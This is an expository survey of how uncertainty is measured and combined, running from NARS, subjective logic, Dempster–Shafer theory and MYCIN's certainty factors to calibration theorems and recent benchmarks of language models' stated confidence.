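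The choice of k can change which of two answers has the higher expectation. Temple University's *Inference Rules*, a set of teaching notes on NARS, compares an answer that passed 19 of 20 tests with one that passed n out of n. By the formula for e, the second answer has the higher expectation once n reaches 7 if k is 1, 10 if k is 2, and 16 if k is 10. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" with no best value. But if the aim is calibration, developers can use past outcomes to find which k works best for a given kind of question.

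Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty* explains that high "confidence" in NARS makes a statement less sensitive to new evidence but doesn't bring it closer to reality, so confidence is not the probability of being right. In NARS, c = 12/13 means that one more case would make up a thirteenth of the evidence, whereas the 12/13 reached after the archive's confirmation meant that 12 of every 13 such answers are right. After 500 heads in 1,000 throws of a coin, "this coin lands heads" has a confidence of 0.999 and an expectation of 0.5. Calibration should therefore be tested on the expectation, e.

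An example in Wang's 1993 paper shows the difference. A user tells NARS that about 90% of doves fly, that about 90% of swans fly and that no penguins do. NARS draws a weak generalisation about birds from each species and merges the three into "birds fly", with a frequency of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.548. Each species contributes the same amount of evidence, so the 0.6 depends on which birds the user happened to mention. Adding more species chosen in the same way would raise the confidence without making the frequency more representative.

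*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) describes a working program that uses these formulas with k = 1 to choose actions. Ranking actions by expectation keeps an action that succeeded once by luck from outranking one with a long good record. The program did about as well as Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, on tasks where the current state was enough to predict the next. Hammer measured the program's task performance, so the results don't establish that its expectations were calibrated.

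### Combining sources that disagree

Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in the 1990s, divides an opinion into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1. It adds a base rate a, the probability to use when there is no evidence. With k usually set to 2,

b = w+/(w + k), d = (w − w+)/(w + k), u = k/(w + k)

projected probability = b + a × u

Uncertainty in subjective logic is 1 minus the NARS confidence, and the projected probability equals the NARS expectation when the base rate is one half. Independent opinions combine by adding their evidence, as in NARS. Subjective logic improves on NARS by allowing other base rates. For a disease that one patient in 100 has, it can start at 1%, while the NARS formula always starts at 50%. Subjective logic can also give less weight to a source that the system only partly trusts.

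Dempster–Shafer theory lets a source assign belief to a set of possibilities, such as "meningitis or concussion", without dividing it between them. To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies each belief from one by each belief from the other and assigns the product to the possibilities they share. It then discards the products of incompatible beliefs and scales up the rest so that they sum to 1.

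Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, criticized the scaling step with an example about two doctors. One gives meningitis 0.99, the other gives concussion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. They overlap only on the tumour, where the product is 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as conflict and scales the tumour's value up to 1, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

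The inputs partly cause this result, because each doctor has completely ruled out the other's main diagnosis. The table shows the results if each doctor instead moves 0.001 from their own main diagnosis to the other doctor's, or if the system treats each doctor as 90% reliable and assigns the remaining 10% to "any of the three".

| Method | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
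| Dempster's rule, original figures | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, 0.001 for the other's diagnosis | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, doctors 90% reliable | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| Simple average of the original figures | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 |

Bayes' rule would also give the tumour a probability of 1 if the evidence made the other diagnoses strictly impossible. In practice, though, a user who sees only the final belief of 1 can't tell that nearly all of the evidence conflicted. A system that uses Dempster's rule should therefore also report the degree of conflict, which is 0.9999 here.

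Temple University's notes describe revision in NARS as a form of averaging and Dempster's rule as a form of conjunction. Which is better depends on whether the sources are estimating a rate or giving independent evidence about a single case. If two laboratories each test thousands of samples from a river and find 80% of them contaminated, the combined estimate of the rate should be 80%, but Dempster's rule would turn 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.94. If two independent tests on one patient each have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an infection, and the odds started even, Bayes' rule gives odds of 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. Each test alone would give 0.8, so averaging would ignore the support that the second test adds.

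The laboratories illustrate a tension in Dempster–Shafer theory. The theory counts ordinary probabilities as a special case of its beliefs, and it uses Dempster's rule to combine beliefs from distinct evidence. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, argues that these two claims are inconsistent. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, construct a case with conflicting evidence in which the rule's results differ from those of the law of total probability. They conclude that the rule's results are not, in general, probabilities. If so, we should not expect claims with a Dempster–Shafer belief of 0.8 to be true 80% of the time.

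### Counting the same evidence twice

All of these methods give wrong results if they count the same evidence twice. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, note that the only essential restriction existing versions of the theory placed on Dempster's rule was that the sources be independent. Under Bayes' rule, if both archives copied their entry from one press release, the extra confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the confidence should stay at 92%. A program that mistook five copies for five independent confirmations would raise its confidence from 80% to 99.9%.

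In NARS, counting the same evidence repeatedly mainly distorts later revisions. If the program counts the same 10 cases, 8 of them successes, five times, the frequency stays at 0.8 and the expectation rises only from 0.77 to 0.79. But the program now treats the 10 cases as 50, so 10 new failures lower the frequency only to 0.67 instead of 0.4.

NARS therefore keeps track of which inputs each conclusion came from. If two versions of a statement share evidence, it keeps the one with the higher confidence instead of combining them. The same check prevents circular inference, in which a conclusion ends up supporting the premises that produced it. However, the check can discard useful evidence. If one report covers 10 cases, another covers 9, and they share one, there are 18 distinct cases, but NARS uses only 10. Wang accepts this loss because a system with limited resources can't trace the contribution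 of every case. A Bayesian model can represent the overlap exactly, but only if its designer knows about it.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

Bayes' rule doesn't protect a system from starting with the wrong probabilities, and the system can't use those probabilities to predict that it will be badly calibrated. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves that a coherent Bayesian, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule, is certain that it will be calibrated in the long run.

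Dawid's forecaster gives a chance of rain each day, knowing the weather on all earlier days. A checker selects certain days, such as those with a forecast near 30% or those that follow a wet day, using anything known beforehand but not the weather on the day itself. If the selected days never run out, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the difference between the share of selected days with rain and the average forecast for them shrinking to zero. This is because, by the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error has an expected value of zero whatever happened before, so the average error tends to zero, like average winnings from fair bets.

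Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that she thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not, and over several years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. To stay coherent, she has to attribute this to bad luck rather than correct for it. Dawid advised correcting for it anyway, and treating one's own probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program. That seems right, and it means that recalibrating a sequence of forecasts departs from strict Bayesian reasoning.

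In a published comment on the paper, Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is only a mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. He added that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinite future. This is true, but it makes the theorem less useful, because every real record is finite.

The theorem also assumes that forecasters get feedback on outcomes. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without this feedback, forecasters expect to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if they regard the events as independent. A language model is in this position when it answers a list of test questions without being told which answers were right.

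Dawid thought it doubtful, but not impossible, that some starting probabilities would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) ruled this out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* by describing weather in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, a forecast of 30% makes the chance 80%, and a forecast of 80% makes it 20%.

Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) shows that any finite weather record can continue in a way that ruins a forecaster's calibration, with snow on exactly the days when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Such stretches can recur forever. The sequences on which a given forecaster fails are typical in a precise topological sense, yet a Bayesian forecaster assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it fails. Belot doubts that rationality can require a forecaster to be so certain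 of its own calibration.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats the theorem as a guarantee. It is weaker as a prediction of failure, because "typical" in topology doesn't mean probable, and ordinary weather doesn't respond to forecasts. On the related question of whether Bayesians converge on the truth, *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence is typical for several classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it isn't.

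### Calibration without knowledge

In these examples, the weather is chosen to defeat a known forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can overcome this by randomising. The forecaster might toss a coin to decide between announcing 40% and 50%, with the result hidden until the weather is chosen. Some randomised method is calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper because they thought the result "cannot be true".

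Hart's short proof treats forecasting as a game of T days between a forecaster and a rainmaker. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy, including how it randomises, could easily be calibrated by calculating the chance of rain each day and rounding it to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error. Random variation in the weather adds at most ½√(N/T), because each value is used on only about T/N days on average. If T is N³, the total is at most 1/N.

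The forecaster doesn't know the rainmaker's strategy and, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, doesn't need to. The theorem applies to finite games in which both players can randomise. If the forecaster has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, then one randomised strategy does equally well against all of them. With ten forecast values, the average error is at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days. Reducing it to one point takes 100 values and a million days.

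The guarantee fails if the announced forecast can affect the outcome. For example, a published warning of a bank run may lead depositors to withdraw their money.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about weather, so Foster and Hart argue in *Calibeating* (2023) that the calibration score can't identify expertise. In their example, it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 50% every day is as well calibrated as one who alternates correctly between 100% and 0%, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score, and give a procedure that corrects any series of forecasts as it goes along, removing miscalibration without losing expertise.

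Other tests share this weakness with calibration. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys results about tests that reliably pass anyone who knows how the data arise. Someone who knows only the test can also pass many of these tests. There are exceptions, including one that Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct in *A nonmanipulable test*.

### The best achievable rate

Researchers usually study the total error, which is the sum of the gaps between the actual and predicted numbers of rainy days for each forecast value. Foster and Vohra's method keeps this error to the order of T^(2/3). Nobody improved on that exponent for more than two decades, until *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) lowered it by a small, unspecified amount. The paper also proved that no method can get the error below T^0.54389. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for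 Online Multicalibration* (2026), the best earlier lower bound was T^0.528, from 2021, and before that T^0.5.

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294. Over a million days, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the total error from 10,000 to about 9,500. The advance is mainly theoretical, and most of the gap to the lower bound of about 1,800 remains open.

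These methods reduce calibration error partly by misreporting what the forecaster believes. If it has rained on more than 40% of the days when the forecaster said 40%, the forecaster can offset some of that error by announcing 40% on a day when they believe the chance is 30%.

Dai and Fishelson's proof uses the minimax theorem, so it shows that a good forecaster exists but doesn't give an efficient way to compute its forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (July 2026) gives an efficient method whose error bound also improves on T^(2/3), though it doesn't state an explicit exponent.

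A known method keeps total smooth calibration error, which treats nearby confidences as related, to the order of √T over T forecasts. In November 2026, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* proved that no method can improve on this rate, even when the whole sequence of outcomes is fixed in advance. Ordinary calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.54389 in the worst case, so smooth calibration is provably easier to guarantee over a long run of forecasts.

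## Evaluations of expert systems tuned to specialists' judgements

For most of MYCIN's rules, its team had only specialists' opinions, with no measured likelihood ratios to put into Bayes' rule. Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN's certainty factors in his doctoral thesis, writes in the foreword to Heckerman's *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1991) that builders of early medical programs tried probability theory and then tended to abandon it because a full treatment needed a huge number of conditional probabilities, which were hard to obtain, hard to update and slow to compute with. The usual shortcut, treating findings as independent, made the results inaccurate.

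### Where MYCIN's numbers came from

Some certainty factors came from published statistics, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis. Most came from specialists and mixed probability with the costs and benefits of treatment. Except in rules whose conclusions were certain, the factors clustered around 0.8 for strong associations and 0.2 for weak ones, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The program ignored conclusions with support below 0.2, which probably explains the cluster around that value.

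In 1976 the team argued by email about how precise the numbers should be. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, used factors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 so that many small clues could add up. Bill Clancey, a student on the project, doubted that anyone had a reliable sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1. Jan Aikins, another member, worried that defining the numbers rigorously would invite physicians elsewhere to disagree with them. Yu answered that if a physician on the East Coast had data that contradicted their factors, "we had better know about it". He was right, because the numbers had to be clearly defined before anyone could check them against outcomes.

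### How the factors combine

When two rules support or oppose the same conclusion, with factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as follows:

both positive: x + y(1 − x)

opposite signs: (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

Two negative factors combine like two positive ones, with the sign reversed. Positive factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. If a third rule then contributes −0.3, the result is 0.46/0.7, or about 0.66. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

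Until about 1977 the program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, which would have given 0.46 here. This let one contrary rule outweigh many supporting ones. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of −0.8 would then drop it to 0.199, just below the threshold. Under the revised formula it drops only to 0.995.

Weak evidence also accumulates quickly, a problem the revision did not fix. Ten rules, each with a factor of 0.2, combine to 0.89. The designers knew this but found that it never caused serious trouble with infectious diseases.

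If a rule's premise is uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the premise's certainty factor by the rule's. For example, if an earlier conclusion with a factor of 0.66 triggers a rule with a factor of 0.8, the new conclusion gets a factor of about 0.53.

### The blinded comparison with physicians

An early evaluation of MYCIN's advice on blood infections was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, therefore hid who had written each prescription. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was the tenth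 prescription for each case.

Eight specialists from other institutions recommended their own treatment for each case. They then rated the ten prescriptions as equivalent to theirs, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable, without knowing that one prescriber was a program. They accepted MYCIN's prescriptions in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, the best of them scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. A majority of the evaluators accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, compared with an average of 4.4 cases for the faculty.

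The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall, but this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist, whose score was only two ratings lower. Seven acceptances in ten cases are compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 35% to 93%. The trial is good evidence that the program's advice on hard cases was in the same range as specialists' advice, but ten patients were too few to show much more.

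The evaluators' approval was also an inconsistent measure of quality. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators, but the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. One faculty specialist's prescriptions covered every treatable organism in all ten cases but got only 42.5% approval, while those of the specialist with 62.5% approval missed one. Evaluators also considered side effects and other organisms that might have been present.

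### What happened when the factors were coarser

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With five steps between 0 and 1, for example, the permitted values were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases where the list of organisms changed | Cases where the treatment changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
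| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Dividing MYCIN's certainty scale into two steps leaves only 0, 0.5 and 1, so rounding to the nearest value turns 0.8 into full certainty and removes rules with a certainty of 0.2. Even then, the treatment stayed the same in seven cases. MYCIN's chains of inference were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so errors had little chance to compound. A single drug also covers many organisms, so the program could list the wrong organisms and still prescribe well.

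The blinded trial provides little evidence about MYCIN's calibration because the evaluators saw only its prescriptions, not the certainty factors behind them. A version with badly distorted factors would have written most of the same prescriptions. The hospital eventually identified the organism in each case, but ten patients yielded too few conclusions at each level of certainty to test calibration. For such a test, the team would also have had to decide what a factor of 0.8 predicted.

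### Heckerman's probabilistic reading

MYCIN's designers had proposed defining certainty factors in terms of probabilities. If evidence raises the probability of a conclusion, the factor is the rise divided by the largest possible rise. If evidence lowers it, the factor is the fall divided by the largest possible fall, with a minus sign. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), written in 1985, showed that this definition conflicts with the program's own arithmetic.

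If a conclusion starts at 40%, then under the definition a factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the −0.5 lowers it to 20% and the 0.7 then raises it to 76%. MYCIN's formula gives a combined factor of 0.4 in either order, so the factors cannot fit the definition.

Heckerman started instead from the properties that the designers wanted, such as indifference to order, and looked for probabilistic quantities that have them. He found infinitely many, all of which depend only on the likelihood ratio. One of them reproduces MYCIN's combining formula exactly. If L is the likelihood ratio,

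factor = 1 − 1/L when L is at least 1

factor = L − 1 when L is below 1

The factors 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3 then correspond to likelihood ratios of 2.5, 1.67 and 0.7. Their product is 2.92, which converts back to a factor of 0.66, the same answer as before.

On this reading, a factor describes a change in confidence and implies no particular probability. Evidence with a factor of 0.66 raises the probability of a conclusion from 50% to 74%, but from 5% to only 13%. A physician who read 0.66 as "66% likely" would be slightly underconfident in the first case and far too confident in the second.

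Heckerman reports that the team asked specialists questions such as how strongly some evidence confirmed a conclusion, but the specialists apparently answered with roughly the probability of the conclusion given that evidence. Such probabilities already reflect how common the organism is, so combining several of them as if they were changes in confidence counts that background rate several times.

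The probabilistic reading also requires the findings to be independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Clancey ran into this problem in 1976 with three invented rules about carrying an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain had a factor of 0.1, many clouds had 0.1, and summer had −0.9. Together they gave −0.71, but he thought the right figure was 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are much stronger evidence in a season when he expects neither. The proper remedy was a single rule for the whole combination, but writing one for every combination of findings would bring back the large tables that the designers had wanted to avoid.

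Independence is even harder to satisfy when there are more than two rival explanations. If a patient does not have disease A, she may have B or C. A finding that points to B also makes B's other typical findings more likely, so the findings are not independent when A is false. MYCIN chose among many organisms, so it routinely violated this condition.

MYCIN's method for chaining rules has no probabilistic interpretation. Heckerman gives an example with two rules: liking solo backpacking counts against being an extrovert, and being an extrovert counts towards doing social work. MYCIN draws no conclusion about social work from the backpacking, because it passes support for a premise along the chain but ignores evidence against the premise.

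Heckerman suggested that MYCIN succeeded despite these faults because its performance may not have depended much on careful treatment of uncertainty. He cited Clancey and Cooper's experiment as support.

### Pathfinder

Heckerman and his colleagues could use their own program, Pathfinder, to test whether the inference method mattered. Pathfinder helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from what they saw under a microscope. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a study from the late 1980s, Heckerman gave three methods the same probabilities, all from one specialist, Bharat Nathwani.

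The first method, simple Bayes, assumed that findings were independent within each disease. The second multiplied likelihood ratios for each disease separately, much as certainty factors do, then scaled the results to sum to 1. The third was a rough adaptation of Dempster–Shafer theory. A pathology resident recorded the findings in 26 cases, and Nathwani rated each method's probabilities from 0 to 10 for how well they matched his own beliefs.

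Nathwani also judged how bad each misdiagnosis would be, which let Heckerman express errors as an equivalent risk of death. The table's last column gives the average extra risk compared with the best diagnosis according to Nathwani's own probabilities.

| Method | Average rating | Best diagnosis chosen, of 24 cases | Extra risk, in chances of death per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
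| Likelihood ratios, similar to certainty factors | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Adapted Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The first two methods led to equally good diagnoses but different confidences, and Nathwani mostly preferred those of simple Bayes. In an example adapted from the paper, three diseases are equally likely at first, and each of ten independent findings occurs in 80% of patients with the first disease, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. If a patient has all ten findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a confidence of 95%, while the method resembling certainty factors gives it only 57%.

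In five cases, however, Nathwani preferred the flatter probabilities of the second method. Heckerman attributes this to some findings being related, which made simple Bayes count the same support twice and produce overconfident probabilities. The second method also counted it twice, but it tended to flatten the result, which partly cancelled the error.

The near-zero rating is weak evidence against Dempster–Shafer theory, because this version left a disease's score unchanged when a finding ruled the disease out. The results omit two of the 26 cases because Nathwani found their lists of findings confusing and the first two methods gave every disease a probability of zero. Dropping these cases was understandable, but it removed failures that a user would have encountered. Bayes' rule can also never revise a probability of zero. Incorrect zeros led to misdiagnosis in 10% of cases, according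 to the teaching slides *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*.

The next step was to build a belief network, a graph that records which findings depend on which. Heckerman and Nathwani's first attempt to draw one for more than 60 diseases and 100 findings failed. They succeeded in about 40 hours once Heckerman had devised a way to build it by comparing two similar diseases at a time. Grouping diseases for which a finding was equally likely cut the number of probabilities Nathwani had to supply from 75,000 to 14,000. This largely answered the practical objections of the 1970s.

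*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared Pathfinder's network with a simpler version that treated findings as independent. Heckerman concluded in his book that the gain in accuracy was well worth the extra work. According to lecture slides by the computer scientist Daphne Koller, the network agreed with an expert panel in 50 of 53 cases and the simpler version agreed in 47. Even if the network corrected three errors and introduced none, that result would be no more surprising than three coin tosses all landing heads. The case for the network therefore depends more on how serious the corrected errors were than on how many there were.

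### Learning the factors from cases

Other researchers kept certainty factors but stopped relying on specialists to set them. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Mahoney and Raymond Mooney at the University of Texas at Austin built Rapture, a program that started from experts' rules and adjusted the factors to fit cases with known answers. It treated the rules as a neural network, with each factor as the strength of a connection, and adjusted the factors using a version of backpropagation, the standard method for training such networks.

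Suppose the combining formula gives a conclusion a confidence of 0.76 from two rules with factors of 0.6 and 0.4, and the conclusion turns out to be true. Raising the first factor by 0.01 would raise the result by 0.006, and raising the second by the same amount would raise it by 0.004. The program therefore raises both factors slightly, the first by more. When the conclusion is false, it lowers them.

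If the training minimises the Brier score, factors learned this way could in principle be much closer to calibrated probabilities than the specialists' numbers. But Mahoney and Mooney mainly tested how many new cases the rules classified correctly, which doesn't measure calibration. Learning also needs many solved cases, and developers often turned to specialists because they had too few cases to learn from.

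### What a panel of specialists can measure

A panel of specialists can judge whether a program's decisions are acceptable, but if it tests only one program, it cannot separate the quality of the rules from that of the numbers attached to them. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's performance to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge and the fact that it never left out a rare disease, neither of which depends on certainty factors. Heckerman's comparison of three methods was more informative on this point because all three used the same knowledge.

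Pathfinder's weakness was that Nathwani supplied the probabilities, the seriousness of each error, the standard of correctness and the ratings. If he had held a mistaken belief about a disease, the program would have reproduced it and he would have rated the program highly for doing so. Outside evaluators, such as those used for MYCIN, reduce this problem but cannot expose errors that the whole profession shares. The same difficulty arises when researchers use annotators' judgements as the target for language models.

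## Benchmark measurements of language models' confidence

Benchmarks avoid Pathfinder's reliance on one specialist, because the answer key exists before a model sees the questions. The evaluator still has to obtain the model's confidence in each answer, and evaluators commonly do this in four ways.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator can read the probability that the model gives each option letter as its next token, then rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. This takes one reply, but it needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. It also works badly when a model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of the final letter no longer reflects much of the earlier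 doubt.

A benchmark can ask any model to state its confidence as a number, usually in the same reply as its answer. The result depends on the wording of the request and on which numbers the model tends to produce.

The evaluator can also ask the same question several times. If seven of ten replies choose C, the confidence in C is 70%. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires ten replies per question, and with free-text answers someone has to judge which ones mean the same thing. It also assigns 100% confidence to a wrong answer if the model gives that answer every time.

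In the fourth method, P(True), the evaluator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses it alongside stated percentages and verbal labels. Because the evaluator supplies the answer, the test can include answers known to be wrong. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that chat-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, even though who wrote an answer doesn't affect whether it is correct.

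Different methods of measuring confidence can give very different results. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, on expert-level chemistry questions. It answered about 30% correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 when confidence was measured from token probabilities, 0.51 from a stated number and 0.59 from three repeated answers.

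In newer work, the best method for measuring confidence depends on the metric. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68. Michael and colleagues compared the two methods on three models and found that stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE in most cases. These results are compatible because ECE doesn't measure discrimination. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested estimation methods on 347,496 reasoning traces from six models, and no method consistently achieved both good discrimination and good calibration.

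### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues gave six English question sets to 11 models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the published results for each set by its number of questions lowers these figures to about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points.

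The table averages the results for each set over the 11 models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN, questions about English passages | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false general knowledge | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR, logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| LifeEval, predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
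| HaluEval, judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The 9-point gap therefore depends on the mix of questions. A benchmark of only SciQ and SAT-EN would have shown language models to be underconfident.

For HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told each model that the answers were its own. OpenAI's o3 gave an average confidence of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were true, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave 96%.

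Difficulty also depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, o3 was right 97% of the time and stated 82% confidence, while Llama 3.1 8B was right 34% of the time and stated 89% confidence. The researchers kept only questions to which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the number of puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe", some of which may have been sensible expressions of doubt.

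### LifeEval

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and estimate how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. The researchers vary the person's sex and current age, and the permitted error, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

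United States life tables give qᵢ, the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. For a person now aged a, the chance of reaching age i is

Sᵢ = (1 − qₐ)(1 − qₐ₊₁) … (1 − qᵢ₋₁)

and the chance that a guess g is within r years of the truth is

Σ Sᵢqᵢ, for i from g − r to g + r

A guess of 78 with a five-year margin covers deaths at ages 73 to 83. The tables give the probability of a death in that range, which the evaluator can compare directly with the model's confidence. An ordinary answer key shows only whether each answer was right. The tables also give the best possible guess, and its chance of success shows how hard the question is. On average, the best guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time.

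With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, but their guesses had only a 10% chance of being within that margin. With a 20-year margin, their confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%.

The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probabilities, averaging 0.94 against 0.48. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed.

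Memorisation may explain part of the difference, because the life tables are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for specific table values in the models' reasoning. It found strong evidence of memorisation in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost none in answers from the two Claude Sonnet models. On answers without such evidence, those two models had ECEs of 0.037 and 0.071, compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o and 0.130 for DeepSeek-V3, so a smaller advantage remains. The two groups also differ in size and age, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the advantage.

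### The hard-easy effect as a statistical artefact

In psychology, the hard-easy effect is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. Xu and colleagues found it in three language models from 2024, whose confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's.

Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. For example, the program that gave 80% confidence to every law and arithmetic answer was overconfident on the harder law questions and underconfident in arithmetic, although it had no specific bias towards overconfidence on hard questions.

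Sorting questions by the models' own success can exaggerate the pattern, because a group with low accuracy will include some answers that were wrong by bad luck. LifeEval avoids this by taking difficulty from the life tables, so its results show that the models' confidence really does not respond to difficulty. Lowering every confidence by the same amount would not fix that. Someone who mostly asks hard questions will still get overconfident answers, whatever the statistical cause.

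### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions by hand and kept them private, so that models could not have learned them in training. There are 50 of each type:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- precise arithmetic, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456
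- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day

Fifteen models answered every question three times and were told that a confidence of 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103, compared with 0.1875 for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105 and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.053.

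The top three differed in how useful their confidence was, but differences in accuracy obscure this. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so giving every answer 76% confidence would have scored 0.182, and its actual score was 0.079 better. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.040 and the volunteer gained 0.103, so the volunteer's confidence was the most useful. Recognising the type of question would have been enough for about half of the volunteer's gain, since giving every answer the volunteer's success rate on that type would have scored 0.157. One volunteer's result is weak evidence about people in general.

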